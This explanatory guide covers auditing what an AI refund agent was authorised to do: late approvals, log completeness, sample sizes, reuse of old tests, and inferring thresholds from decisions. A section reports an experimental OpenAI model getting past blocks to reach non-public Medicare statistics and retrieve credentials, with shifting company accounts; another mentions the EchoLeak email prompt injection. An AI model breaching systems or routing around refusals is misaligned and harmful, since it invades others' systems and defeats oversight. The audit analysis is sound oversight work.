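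The main argument against retroactive approval is that the approver has the benefit of hindsight. In January the head of customer service already knew how the lower threshold had turned out. Suppose four managers each loosen a threshold without asking. Three of the changes go well and are approved afterwards. The fourth loses money, and the manager who made it gets a warning. The log would then show three approved changes, all successful, and the retailer might conclude that its managers judge these risks well. But none of those approvals involved judging a risk, because the outcomes were already known.

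Late approval also can't make up for the lack of scrutiny at the time. If the head of customer service had approved the threshold on 28 November, she might have asked for a weekly sample of refunds that scored between 0.80 and 0.90, or for an end date. And if late approval is easy to get, people have little reason to ask beforehand.

Later approval also affects outsiders who relied on the old setting. If the retailer had told its insurer that a person reviews every case below 0.90, an internal approval in January shouldn't change what the insurer has to cover for December. For the same reason, courts tend to limit ratification that would harm someone else's existing rights. *AS 2201* describes internal control as giving reasonable assurance that a company spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors". A strict reader would take this to mean authorisations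 that already exist, though the standard doesn't address approval after the event.

The auditor is asking what the agent was permitted to do on 9 December, and on that question the arguments against retroactive authorisation seem stronger. The January approval is better understood as the retailer accepting the consequences of the change. It means the retailer won't discipline the team leader or try to recover the money, but it doesn't make the payment authorised at the time. The retailer should therefore describe the refund as "approved on 20 January 2026" and never simply as "authorised".

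Whoever made the change shouldn't be the one to approve it late, and the approver should see the results for the cases the change released. The retailer should also count its late approvals, since a rising number would suggest that people have stopped asking for approval first.

### Testing whether the log is complete

The auditor's answer about 9 December is reliable only if the log is complete as well as accurate. If someone had made another change in early December and reversed it a week later, entries 1 to 8 might omit it even if each entry is accurate.

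Many auditors start from change tickets, the requests staff file before changing something, and check that each was approved. This finds unapproved tickets but misses changes made without a ticket. The team leader filed no ticket on 28 November, so an auditor could have checked every ticket the retailer had and found nothing wrong.

The list of changes therefore has to come from the system itself. For the refund agent, the auditor can sort the decision log by time and mark every point where the identifier changes. Between 10 June 2025 and the end of February 2026, it changes three times, on 14 June, 28 November and 2 February. She then looks for the log entry that explains each change.

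By late February all three changes have an entry, so an auditor who checked only for entries would report a complete log. Auditors also need to check when each entry was recorded. The entry for the 28 November change was added 53 days later, and the log was incomplete until then.

She could also start with the approved baseline, apply each logged change in turn and compare the result with the live settings. On 15 December she would have calculated a threshold of 0.90, while the live value was 0.80. But this method misses unlogged changes that cancel out. If nobody had logged the lowering in November or the return to 0.90 in February, the calculated and live thresholds would both be 0.90 by 3 February.

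The list from the system needs testing too. An export might cover only the last 90 days, leave out administrators or stop at 1,000 rows without warning. The auditor can make a harmless change in a test copy and check whether it appears in the export. She should also watch someone produce the real export or run it herself. Amendments published in the Federal Register (2024) similarly require auditors of listed companies to evaluate the reliability of certain electronic information that a company gives them as evidence. The PCAOB adds that tests of a company's controls over such information should include its general IT controls where these apply.

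The identifiers in the decision records also wouldn't show a change to a setting that someone reversed before the next case arrived. That hardly matters for this purpose, because the agent made no decisions under the changed setting.

### Why a sample of 25 proves little

Auditors often test a sample of changes, and 25 is a common size. Suppose all 25 have proper entries. If a share $p$ of all changes lack one, the chance of drawing 25 good ones is about $(1-p)^{25}$. The largest share that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

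$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.113$$

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the log is missing no more than about 11% of changes. In a system with 400 changes a year, about 40 could be missing. She would need to test 59 items without finding an exception to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Even a low rate of missing changes matters for escalation thresholds, because a single missing change can affect thousands of decisions. The 0.80 threshold was in force for about 66 days, and at 333 cases a day, the agent handled roughly 22,000 cases under it.

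Sampling is also a poor way to find one missing entry. If a list has 40 changes and one lacks an entry, a random sample of 25 will miss it about 38% of the time. Checking the other 15 might take an hour, so when the list is short, the auditor should check all of it.

A large organisation with thousands of changes can't always check every one. It can first sort the changes, then check all those that could affect which cases reach a person and a sample of the rest.

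### Relying on an earlier test

Suppose that in June 2025 the auditor tested the code that compares each refund with the limit. The code paid a refund of £300.00 and escalated one of £300.01. A year later she wants to rely on that test instead of repeating it.

*AS 2201* lets an auditor rely on an old test of a fully automated control, which it calls benchmarking. It allows this because such a control isn't subject to human lapses, so if it worked last year and nobody has changed it, it should still work. The auditor has to verify that the control hasn't changed since the test. The company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations also have to be effective, and the auditor has to keep testing them.

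The standard doesn't set an interval for repeating the test. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, says that three years is generally considered appropriate, and that high-risk areas such as revenue typically don't qualify. Refunds reduce revenue, so a cautious auditor might rule out the refund agent from the start.

The retailer would have trouble meeting the conditions anyway. In November its team leader changed a live threshold without approval or a log entry, which is good evidence that its controls over access and changes were ineffective. The comparison code may be the same as in June, but the auditor no longer has good reason to assume it is.

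She would also have to check the values separately from the code. PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest correctly but depends on a table of rates. Similarly, the test of the refund code shows that the agent follows whatever limit it has, not that the limit is right.

A model update is a harder problem because it can make the old test ineffective even when the code and the threshold are unchanged. The code would still compare the score with 0.90 correctly, but if the new model is more confident, fewer doubtful cases will reach a person.

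*AS 2201* describes a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts. Once negative amounts appear, the control stops being effective, although nobody has changed it. A confidence threshold relies on a similar assumption, that 0.90 still means roughly what it meant when the retailer chose it.

*AS 2201* considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when program changes are a remote possibility, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers see or modify the source code. That reasoning doesn't apply to hosted models, because the vendor can change the model at any time even though the customer can't. The standard also treats a report of when the vendor last built the software as useful evidence, but a vendor that updates a model under the same name may not offer one.

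An unchanged configuration identifier, such as the hash Quadri describes, helps rule out changes by the customer but not a silent change by the vendor.

How long the auditor can rely on an old test therefore depends on the form of the threshold. A money limit in ordinary code is well suited to benchmarking. She should rely on a test of a confidence threshold only until the model version changes, and if the model is hosted, she should also rerun a set of known cases. An instruction in a prompt isn't really suited to benchmarking, because its effect can vary from one run to the next.

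### The OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia. The agency is responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The website publishes totals and is separate from patients' records. The model was in internal training and evaluation, but the same six steps apply to it.

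Even the date of the breach needs care, because sources give different days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives 18 June, as most reports do. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, gives around 4–5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time (UTC+10). That is 18:00–19:00 UTC on 18 June, or late morning in San Francisco, so the accounts probably agree. But someone at Services Australia who searched the agency's logs for 18 June, local time, would have looked at the wrong day.

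The public evidence for the authorised scope comes from OpenAI's own statements, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length. The task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, and OpenAI's models were "supposed to answer these questions using publicly published statistics". These late-September statements describe what the company expected in June. They don't reproduce the instruction the agent received or show whether anyone had written the expectation down as a rule.

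OpenAI also described the agent's departure from that scope in three ways. It wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the models accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to". A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that they did so "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had earlier said that the models "took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

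The company may have meant the same thing each time, but an auditor couldn't treat these phrases as equivalent. A research agent constantly does things that nobody directed, such as choosing which page to open next, and most of them are within its permission. "Not authorised" implies that a limit existed, while "not intended" would be true even if nobody had set one.

Less is public about the deployed settings. OpenAI said that the model ran without the full set of safeguards in its public products. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Kwon told the inquiry that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. These additions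 suggest that the controls in June were weaker, but they don't show what those controls were.

The agent's actions are much better documented. According to Information Age's timeline, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare statistics server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying there were blocks "telling the AI agent, 'no'", and that the agent found a way around them.

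OpenAI's account of these actions changed over time, so an investigator would need the date of each statement. The company's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In the statement quoted by IT-Online, less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have found more in between, or it may have used the word differently. Either way, anyone who acted on the email in mid-September had a different account from someone who read the later apology.

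Unusually, two organisations each held part of the authority to approve the agent's actions. OpenAI could decide what its agent was allowed to attempt, but only the Australian government could allow anyone into the non-public files. Even if OpenAI had logged and approved every setting, that would not have authorised the access, and OpenAI could not authorise it afterwards either.

What the government authorised isn't always clear either. At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and configuration details. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depended on the access policies of the agency that ran the reporting system.

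An auditor could conclude with high confidence that the access to the Medicare portal was unauthorised, since OpenAI and the Australian government both say so. She couldn't tell whether the agent broke a written limit at OpenAI or the company had never set one. None of the accounts cited here quotes the agent's instructions or network permissions, or names the person who approved running it with internet access and reduced safeguards. The accounts also don't mention an escalation threshold, such as a rule that the agent must stop and ask a person when a website refuses a request. Infosecurity Magazine, discussing the case, argues that an agent shouldn't quietly treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route.

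OpenAI may well have these records. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and in its email it offered to give Services Australia supporting evidence. To settle what the agent was authorised to do, the company would have to produce the task text, the network settings and the approval for the run, all timestamped before 18:00 UTC on 18 June.

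## Estimating a threshold when the record is missing

Suppose the retailer had never recorded configuration identifiers and nobody had logged the change of 28 November 2025. In February 2026 the auditor would know that the approved confidence threshold was 0.90 and that the agent had paid a £280 refund at a confidence of 0.84 on 9 December. She would need other evidence to find out what the live threshold had been and when it changed.

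### Substitutes for the change log

The table lists the usual substitutes, starting with the strongest evidence of the deployed setting. A source ranks higher if it contains the threshold value itself and if people with a stake in the answer had little chance to influence the source.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment snapshots and backups | The exact value of every stored setting at one moment | What happened between two copies |
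| Platform audit logs | The time of a change and the account that made it | Often the old and new values |
| Decision logs | A range for the threshold and a period for the change | The exact value, and who changed it |
| Tickets and messages | What somebody asked for or agreed to, and perhaps why | Whether anyone carried it out |
| Recollection | Where to look for better evidence | Most dates and values |

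If the retailer had backups of the console from 02:00 on 28 and 29 November, the first would contain a threshold of 0.90 and the second 0.80. That would confirm both values and place the change within a 24-hour period. The auditor should still check that the agent took its settings from the backed-up system.

An audit log entry that reads only "settings modified" is much more useful alongside two backups, one from before the change and one from after. The log gives the time of the change and the account that made it, and the backups give the old and new values.

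The order changes if the question is what the retailer authorised. A dated email in which the head of customer service agrees to 0.80 is good evidence of approval. Backups are not evidence of approval, however many there are.

Although memory ranks last, the auditor should interview people early, because they may know of a forgotten spreadsheet or chat thread. She should interview them before showing them her estimate, or the team leader may unintentionally adjust her own account to fit it.

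### Finding the value from the decisions

If the scores and outcomes survive, the auditor can work out a fixed threshold $\tau$ quite precisely. The agent pays only if the score is at least $\tau$, so

$$\text{highest escalated score} < \tau \le \text{lowest score paid automatically}$$

She first removes every case that a person saw for a reason other than its score, such as a refund above £300 or a gift. Among the remaining cases on 27 November, the highest score that was escalated was 0.897, and the lowest score among the cases paid was 0.902. On 29 November the figures were 0.796 and 0.803. If the console accepts only two decimal places, the threshold must have been 0.90 on the first day and 0.80 on the second. If it accepts three, 0.90 is still the most likely value for the first day, but somebody could have typed 0.899.

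How narrow this bracket is depends on the number of cases. If $n$ scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they divide the range into $n+1$ gaps with an average width of $1/(n+1)$. The threshold is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, so the gap that contains it is wider than average:

$$\text{expected width of the bracket} \approx \frac{2}{n+1}$$

Real scores aren't spread evenly, so the number of scores near the threshold matters most. If 40 of the agent's 333 cases a day score between 0.80 and 0.90, scores in that range are as dense as 400 spread evenly over the whole range, which gives an expected width of $2/401 \approx 0.005$. The brackets on the two days were 0.005 and 0.007 wide.

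A month of cases would narrow the bracket to about 0.0002, but only if the threshold stayed the same all month. If the auditor pooled the two days, the highest escalated score would be 0.897 and the lowest paid score 0.803, and no single threshold could fit both. This contradiction would show that the threshold moved or that another rule affected the decisions.

The method is less precise for the money limit because refunds cluster at the prices of the retailer's goods. If the retailer sells many coats at £299 and nothing between £300 and £340, a limit of £300 would produce the same decision log as a limit of £330.

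### Finding the time of the change

Only cases that scored between 0.80 and 0.90 can help date the change, since the agent would escalate them under the old threshold and pay them under the new one. At 17:55 UTC on 28 November, the agent escalated a refund that scored 0.86. The next case in that range scored 0.83, and the agent paid it at 19:10, so the change happened within those 75 minutes. A refund that scored 0.95 and was paid at 18:20 wouldn't narrow the period, because the agent would pay it under either threshold.

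If $r$ of these informative cases arrive per hour at random times, the last one before the change comes on average $1/r$ hours earlier and the first one after it $1/r$ hours later. The expected period is

$$\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r} = \frac{2}{r} \text{ hours}$$

With 40 informative cases a day, $r$ is about 1.7 and the expected period is 1.2 hours. It would be longer at night, when fewer customers write in. A smaller change is harder to date. If the team leader had lowered the threshold only to 0.89, perhaps 4 cases a day would have been informative, and the expected period would have been 12 hours.

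All of this assumes that the threshold changed only once. The team leader could have lowered it at 18:00, restored it at 18:10 and lowered it again at 18:40. If no informative case arrived in the first ten minutes, the decision log would look the same as if the only change had been at 18:40.

### Thresholds that researchers have recovered

Economists and medical researchers often compare people just above and just below a cutoff, a method called a regression discontinuity design. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) defines the design by a score, a cutoff and a rule that assigns treatment based on which side of the cutoff a person falls. Researchers usually take the cutoff from an official document, which can be a mistake.

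*Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff* (Kowalska, van de Wiel and van der Pas, 2024) reanalyses data from an HIV treatment programme. Under national guidelines, patients could start treatment immediately if they had fewer than 350 CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per microlitre of blood. The paper estimates the cutoff from 6,819 patients' records instead of assuming it was 350. The best estimate was 355, with a 95% interval of 354 to 358, and a narrower set of 3,507 patients gave the same result.

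In the terms used for AI systems, the authorised threshold was 350 and the deployed one was probably 355. Earlier researchers had analysed the same data by accepted methods and missed the difference. They had tested whether the data were consistent with a cutoff at 350, and Kowalska and colleagues suspect that 350 passed because it was so close to the real cutoff. An auditor who checked only whether the decisions looked compatible with the approved limit could make the same mistake. She should estimate the threshold first and then compare it with the approved one.

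The HIV estimate is less certain than the estimate for the refund agent because doctors didn't follow the rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff changed the probability of immediate treatment by only about 28 percentage points. When every decision follows the rule, the cutoff is easy to find.

Lenders' thresholds can also be inferred from their decisions. *Real Effects of Search Frictions in Consumer Credit Markets* (2023) looked for sudden changes in American car loan rates as borrowers' credit scores rose. More than half of the lenders had at least one. Some charged noticeably less at a score of 600 than at 599, and across all detected thresholds, borrowers just above paid on average 1.37 percentage points less than those just below. The industry has no standard set of cutoffs, so most borrowers probably didn't know where their lender's were.

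### Where the method fails

**Several thresholds acting together.** *Effect Identification and Unit Categorization in the Multi-Score Regression Discontinuity Design* (2025), which applies these methods to LED manufacturing, describes rules that combine several cutoffs with "and" and "or". The refund agent has such a rule. It pays only when a case passes every check, so an escalation shows that at least one check failed but not which. If the auditor left in an escalated £450 refund that scored 0.97, she would wrongly conclude that the confidence threshold was above 0.97.

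She can often separate the thresholds in steps. If the agent paid £290 that day without review, the money limit was at least £290. A £250 refund was therefore within the limit, and if it was escalated, the reason was probably its score. But a rule that never decides a case by itself leaves no evidence. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, for example, the gap rule picked out only images that the confidence rule had already caught.

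The same LED paper distinguishes the decision a rule assigns from the one people implement. If a supervisor releases a refund by hand and the log records it as automatic, one such override at 0.72 would make the estimated threshold far too low.

Without scores, the auditor has only the outcomes, and she can mistake a difference in customers' scores for a difference in thresholds. Suppose 1% of the automatic refunds to long-standing customers turn out to be wrong, compared with 3% for new customers. This could suggest that the agent had a looser threshold for new customers, but a single threshold of 0.90 would produce the same figures if most long-standing customers scored about 0.99 and most new ones about 0.97.

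In *The problem of infra-marginality in outcome tests for discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) address this problem in policing with a method that estimates each group's decision thresholds and distribution of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that simpler comparisons of outcomes could give misleading results in practice. The retailer could try something similar, but its estimate would depend on what it assumed about the missing scores. If it still had the old requests and the same model, running the requests again would be better, though a case near the threshold might get a different score the second time.

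Many organisations send a few cases to staff at random to check quality. If the retailer did this with 2% of cases, the highest escalated score on any day could easily be 0.99. The lowest paid score would still be a valid upper bound, and the auditor can find a lower bound by looking at groups of neighbouring scores. If all four cases between 0.88 and 0.89 went to staff, the chance that random sampling picked all of them is $0.02^4$, less than one in a million, so the threshold was almost certainly higher than those scores.

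**Thresholds that differ by customer group.** If loyal customers have a threshold of 0.80 and everyone else has 0.90, the combined data will look as if the threshold changed when it didn't. The auditor can analyse each group separately if the log shows which group each customer belongs to. Kowalska and colleagues describe a Dutch register of joint replacements in which each hospital could choose its own age cutoff for a surgical technique. Researchers couldn't tell which cutoff applied to which patient because they couldn't identify the hospitals from the register.

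Splitting the data also makes the estimates less precise. If loyal customers account for 5% of cases, one day's bracket for them would be about 0.10 wide instead of 0.005, and the auditor would need nearly three weeks of cases to narrow it to 0.005.

If the model changed at the same time as the threshold, the auditor can still work out what the threshold was set to, provided the decision log contains the scores the agent used. But she can't conclude that the agent became more or less cautious, because a threshold of 0.80 with the new model might be as strict as 0.90 with the old one. If the scores are missing, she can't even tell whether a fall in escalations came from the threshold or the model. Rescoring old requests with the new model doesn't help, because the agent never used those scores.

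A written instruction to escalate when a customer is distressed has no numeric cutoff for an auditor to find. The auditor can estimate how often the agent escalated certain kinds of message, but that rate depends on the model as well as the instruction's wording.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that escalation behaviour can differ greatly between models. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, let it decide whether to escalate, and estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 91% for GPT-5-nano but 53% for GPT-5-mini, two models from the same company. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which is impossible for a prediction. Some models also escalated more often at certain higher accuracies than at lower ones. A single number is therefore only a rough summary of this behaviour, and an auditor who reported it as "the threshold"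 would mislead readers.

### What investigators need developers to keep

Some of these failures come from missing data that a developer or customer could have kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes retaining logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used, so that investigators can find the cause of an incident.

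They recommend storing the complete inputs and outputs of every component by default, with timestamps and an identifier for the model or component. Ordinary code outside the model often applies the threshold, so a log of the model's answers alone might omit the threshold. They also recommend a change log for each new model version, covering its training and any changes to the surrounding software. For tools with public documentation, they suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident. A customer could also use archived documentation to recover a vendor's old default threshold.

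Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data through hidden instructions in an email. Public advisories described what could happen, but not how Copilot's filters were designed. To establish how the defences failed, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the change logs for those defences.

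Short retention periods are a serious obstacle. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept an organisation's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. Under a 30-day policy, the records of 28 November would have been gone by the end of December, two months before the retailer's auditor needed them. The paper suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. The retailer would be wise to keep its own decision log, whatever its supplier retains.

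The proposed framework has not been tested on a set of real investigations. Its list of useful information includes the system's version and configuration, but not who approved a setting or why. This omission is understandable because the framework is meant to help explain why an agent failed, but a developer could follow every recommendation and still be unable to show what it had authorised the agent to do.

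### What decisions can't reveal

Estimating a threshold from past decisions can't show whether anyone authorised it. An auditor can establish from the refunds that the live threshold fell to 0.80 on a Friday evening, but the refunds would look the same whether the head of customer service had approved the change, the team leader had acted alone, or an intruder had got into the console.

More data wouldn't explain why a threshold was set where it was. Kowalska and colleagues located the HIV cutoff to within a few cells but had no information to explain why it differed from the guideline. The researchers who studied car loans could only suggest that some lenders' cutoffs were left over from the days of printed rate sheets. U.S. Bank's look-back review showed how many reports the bank had failed to file, but investigators learned from emails and memos why it had capped its alerts.

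### Writing up the estimate

The finding should keep the observations apart from the conclusions, and give the assumptions behind them. The auditor might write:

Between 17:55 and 19:10 UTC on 28 November 2025, the refund agent's live confidence threshold fell from 0.90 to 0.80. Decision records from 27 and 29 November narrow the two values to 0.897–0.902 and 0.796–0.803, and 0.90 and 0.80 are the only values in those ranges that the console accepts, because it allows only two decimal places. This estimate assumes that the threshold changed only once and that no unknown rule affected these cases. The last approved value on record is 0.90. A search of the change log, tickets and staff email found no approval or reason for the change and no name attached to it.

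"A search found no approval" is more accurate than "nobody approved it", because an approval by phone would leave no record. Listing the places already searched also lets someone else look elsewhere.

The estimate belongs in the change log as a new entry, labelled as a reconstruction. Its effective time should be the whole 75-minute period, not the midpoint.

The approver field should stay empty when the approver is unknown, although the log can display "unknown" to readers. The query in the previous section treats any entry with text in that field as authorised, so if the software stored the word "unknown" there, the query would return 0.80 as an approved threshold.

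### Starting again after a gap

The retailer now needs a new baseline. Before changing anything, it should save the live settings, export any platform logs that are about to expire, and pause deletion of decision records from the affected period, as far as data protection law allows.

It should then decide what the settings ought to be. Approving the live values just because they are already in use would also approve any mistakes in them. The head of customer service should compare them with the last approved baseline and judge each difference as if it were a new proposal.

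Suppose she approves a limit of £300 and a threshold of 0.90 on 2 March 2026. The new baseline takes effect that day. If she backdated it to November, the log would appear to show a continuous history that the retailer doesn't have.

The log should also contain an entry for the gap. The gap starts on the last date the retailer can show that the log matched the live system, which may be well before the first known error. If someone last compared every setting on 14 June 2025, the gap runs from then until 2 March, even though the only change the auditor found was in November. Other settings may have changed during that time without affecting any case she examined.

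A new log can start with a hash of the old one, errors included, so that nobody can later alter the old entries unnoticed. The retailer should send the new log's first hash to its external auditor that day, then make a harmless test change and confirm that the log records it.

The refunds paid during the gap still need attention. The lower threshold lasted about 66 days. At 40 cases a day between 0.80 and 0.90, roughly 2,600 customers received a refund that a person would otherwise have reviewed first. Staff could check a few hundred of these refunds to estimate how much the change cost.

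If an email approving the change turns up in April, the retailer should add it as a correction with April's date.
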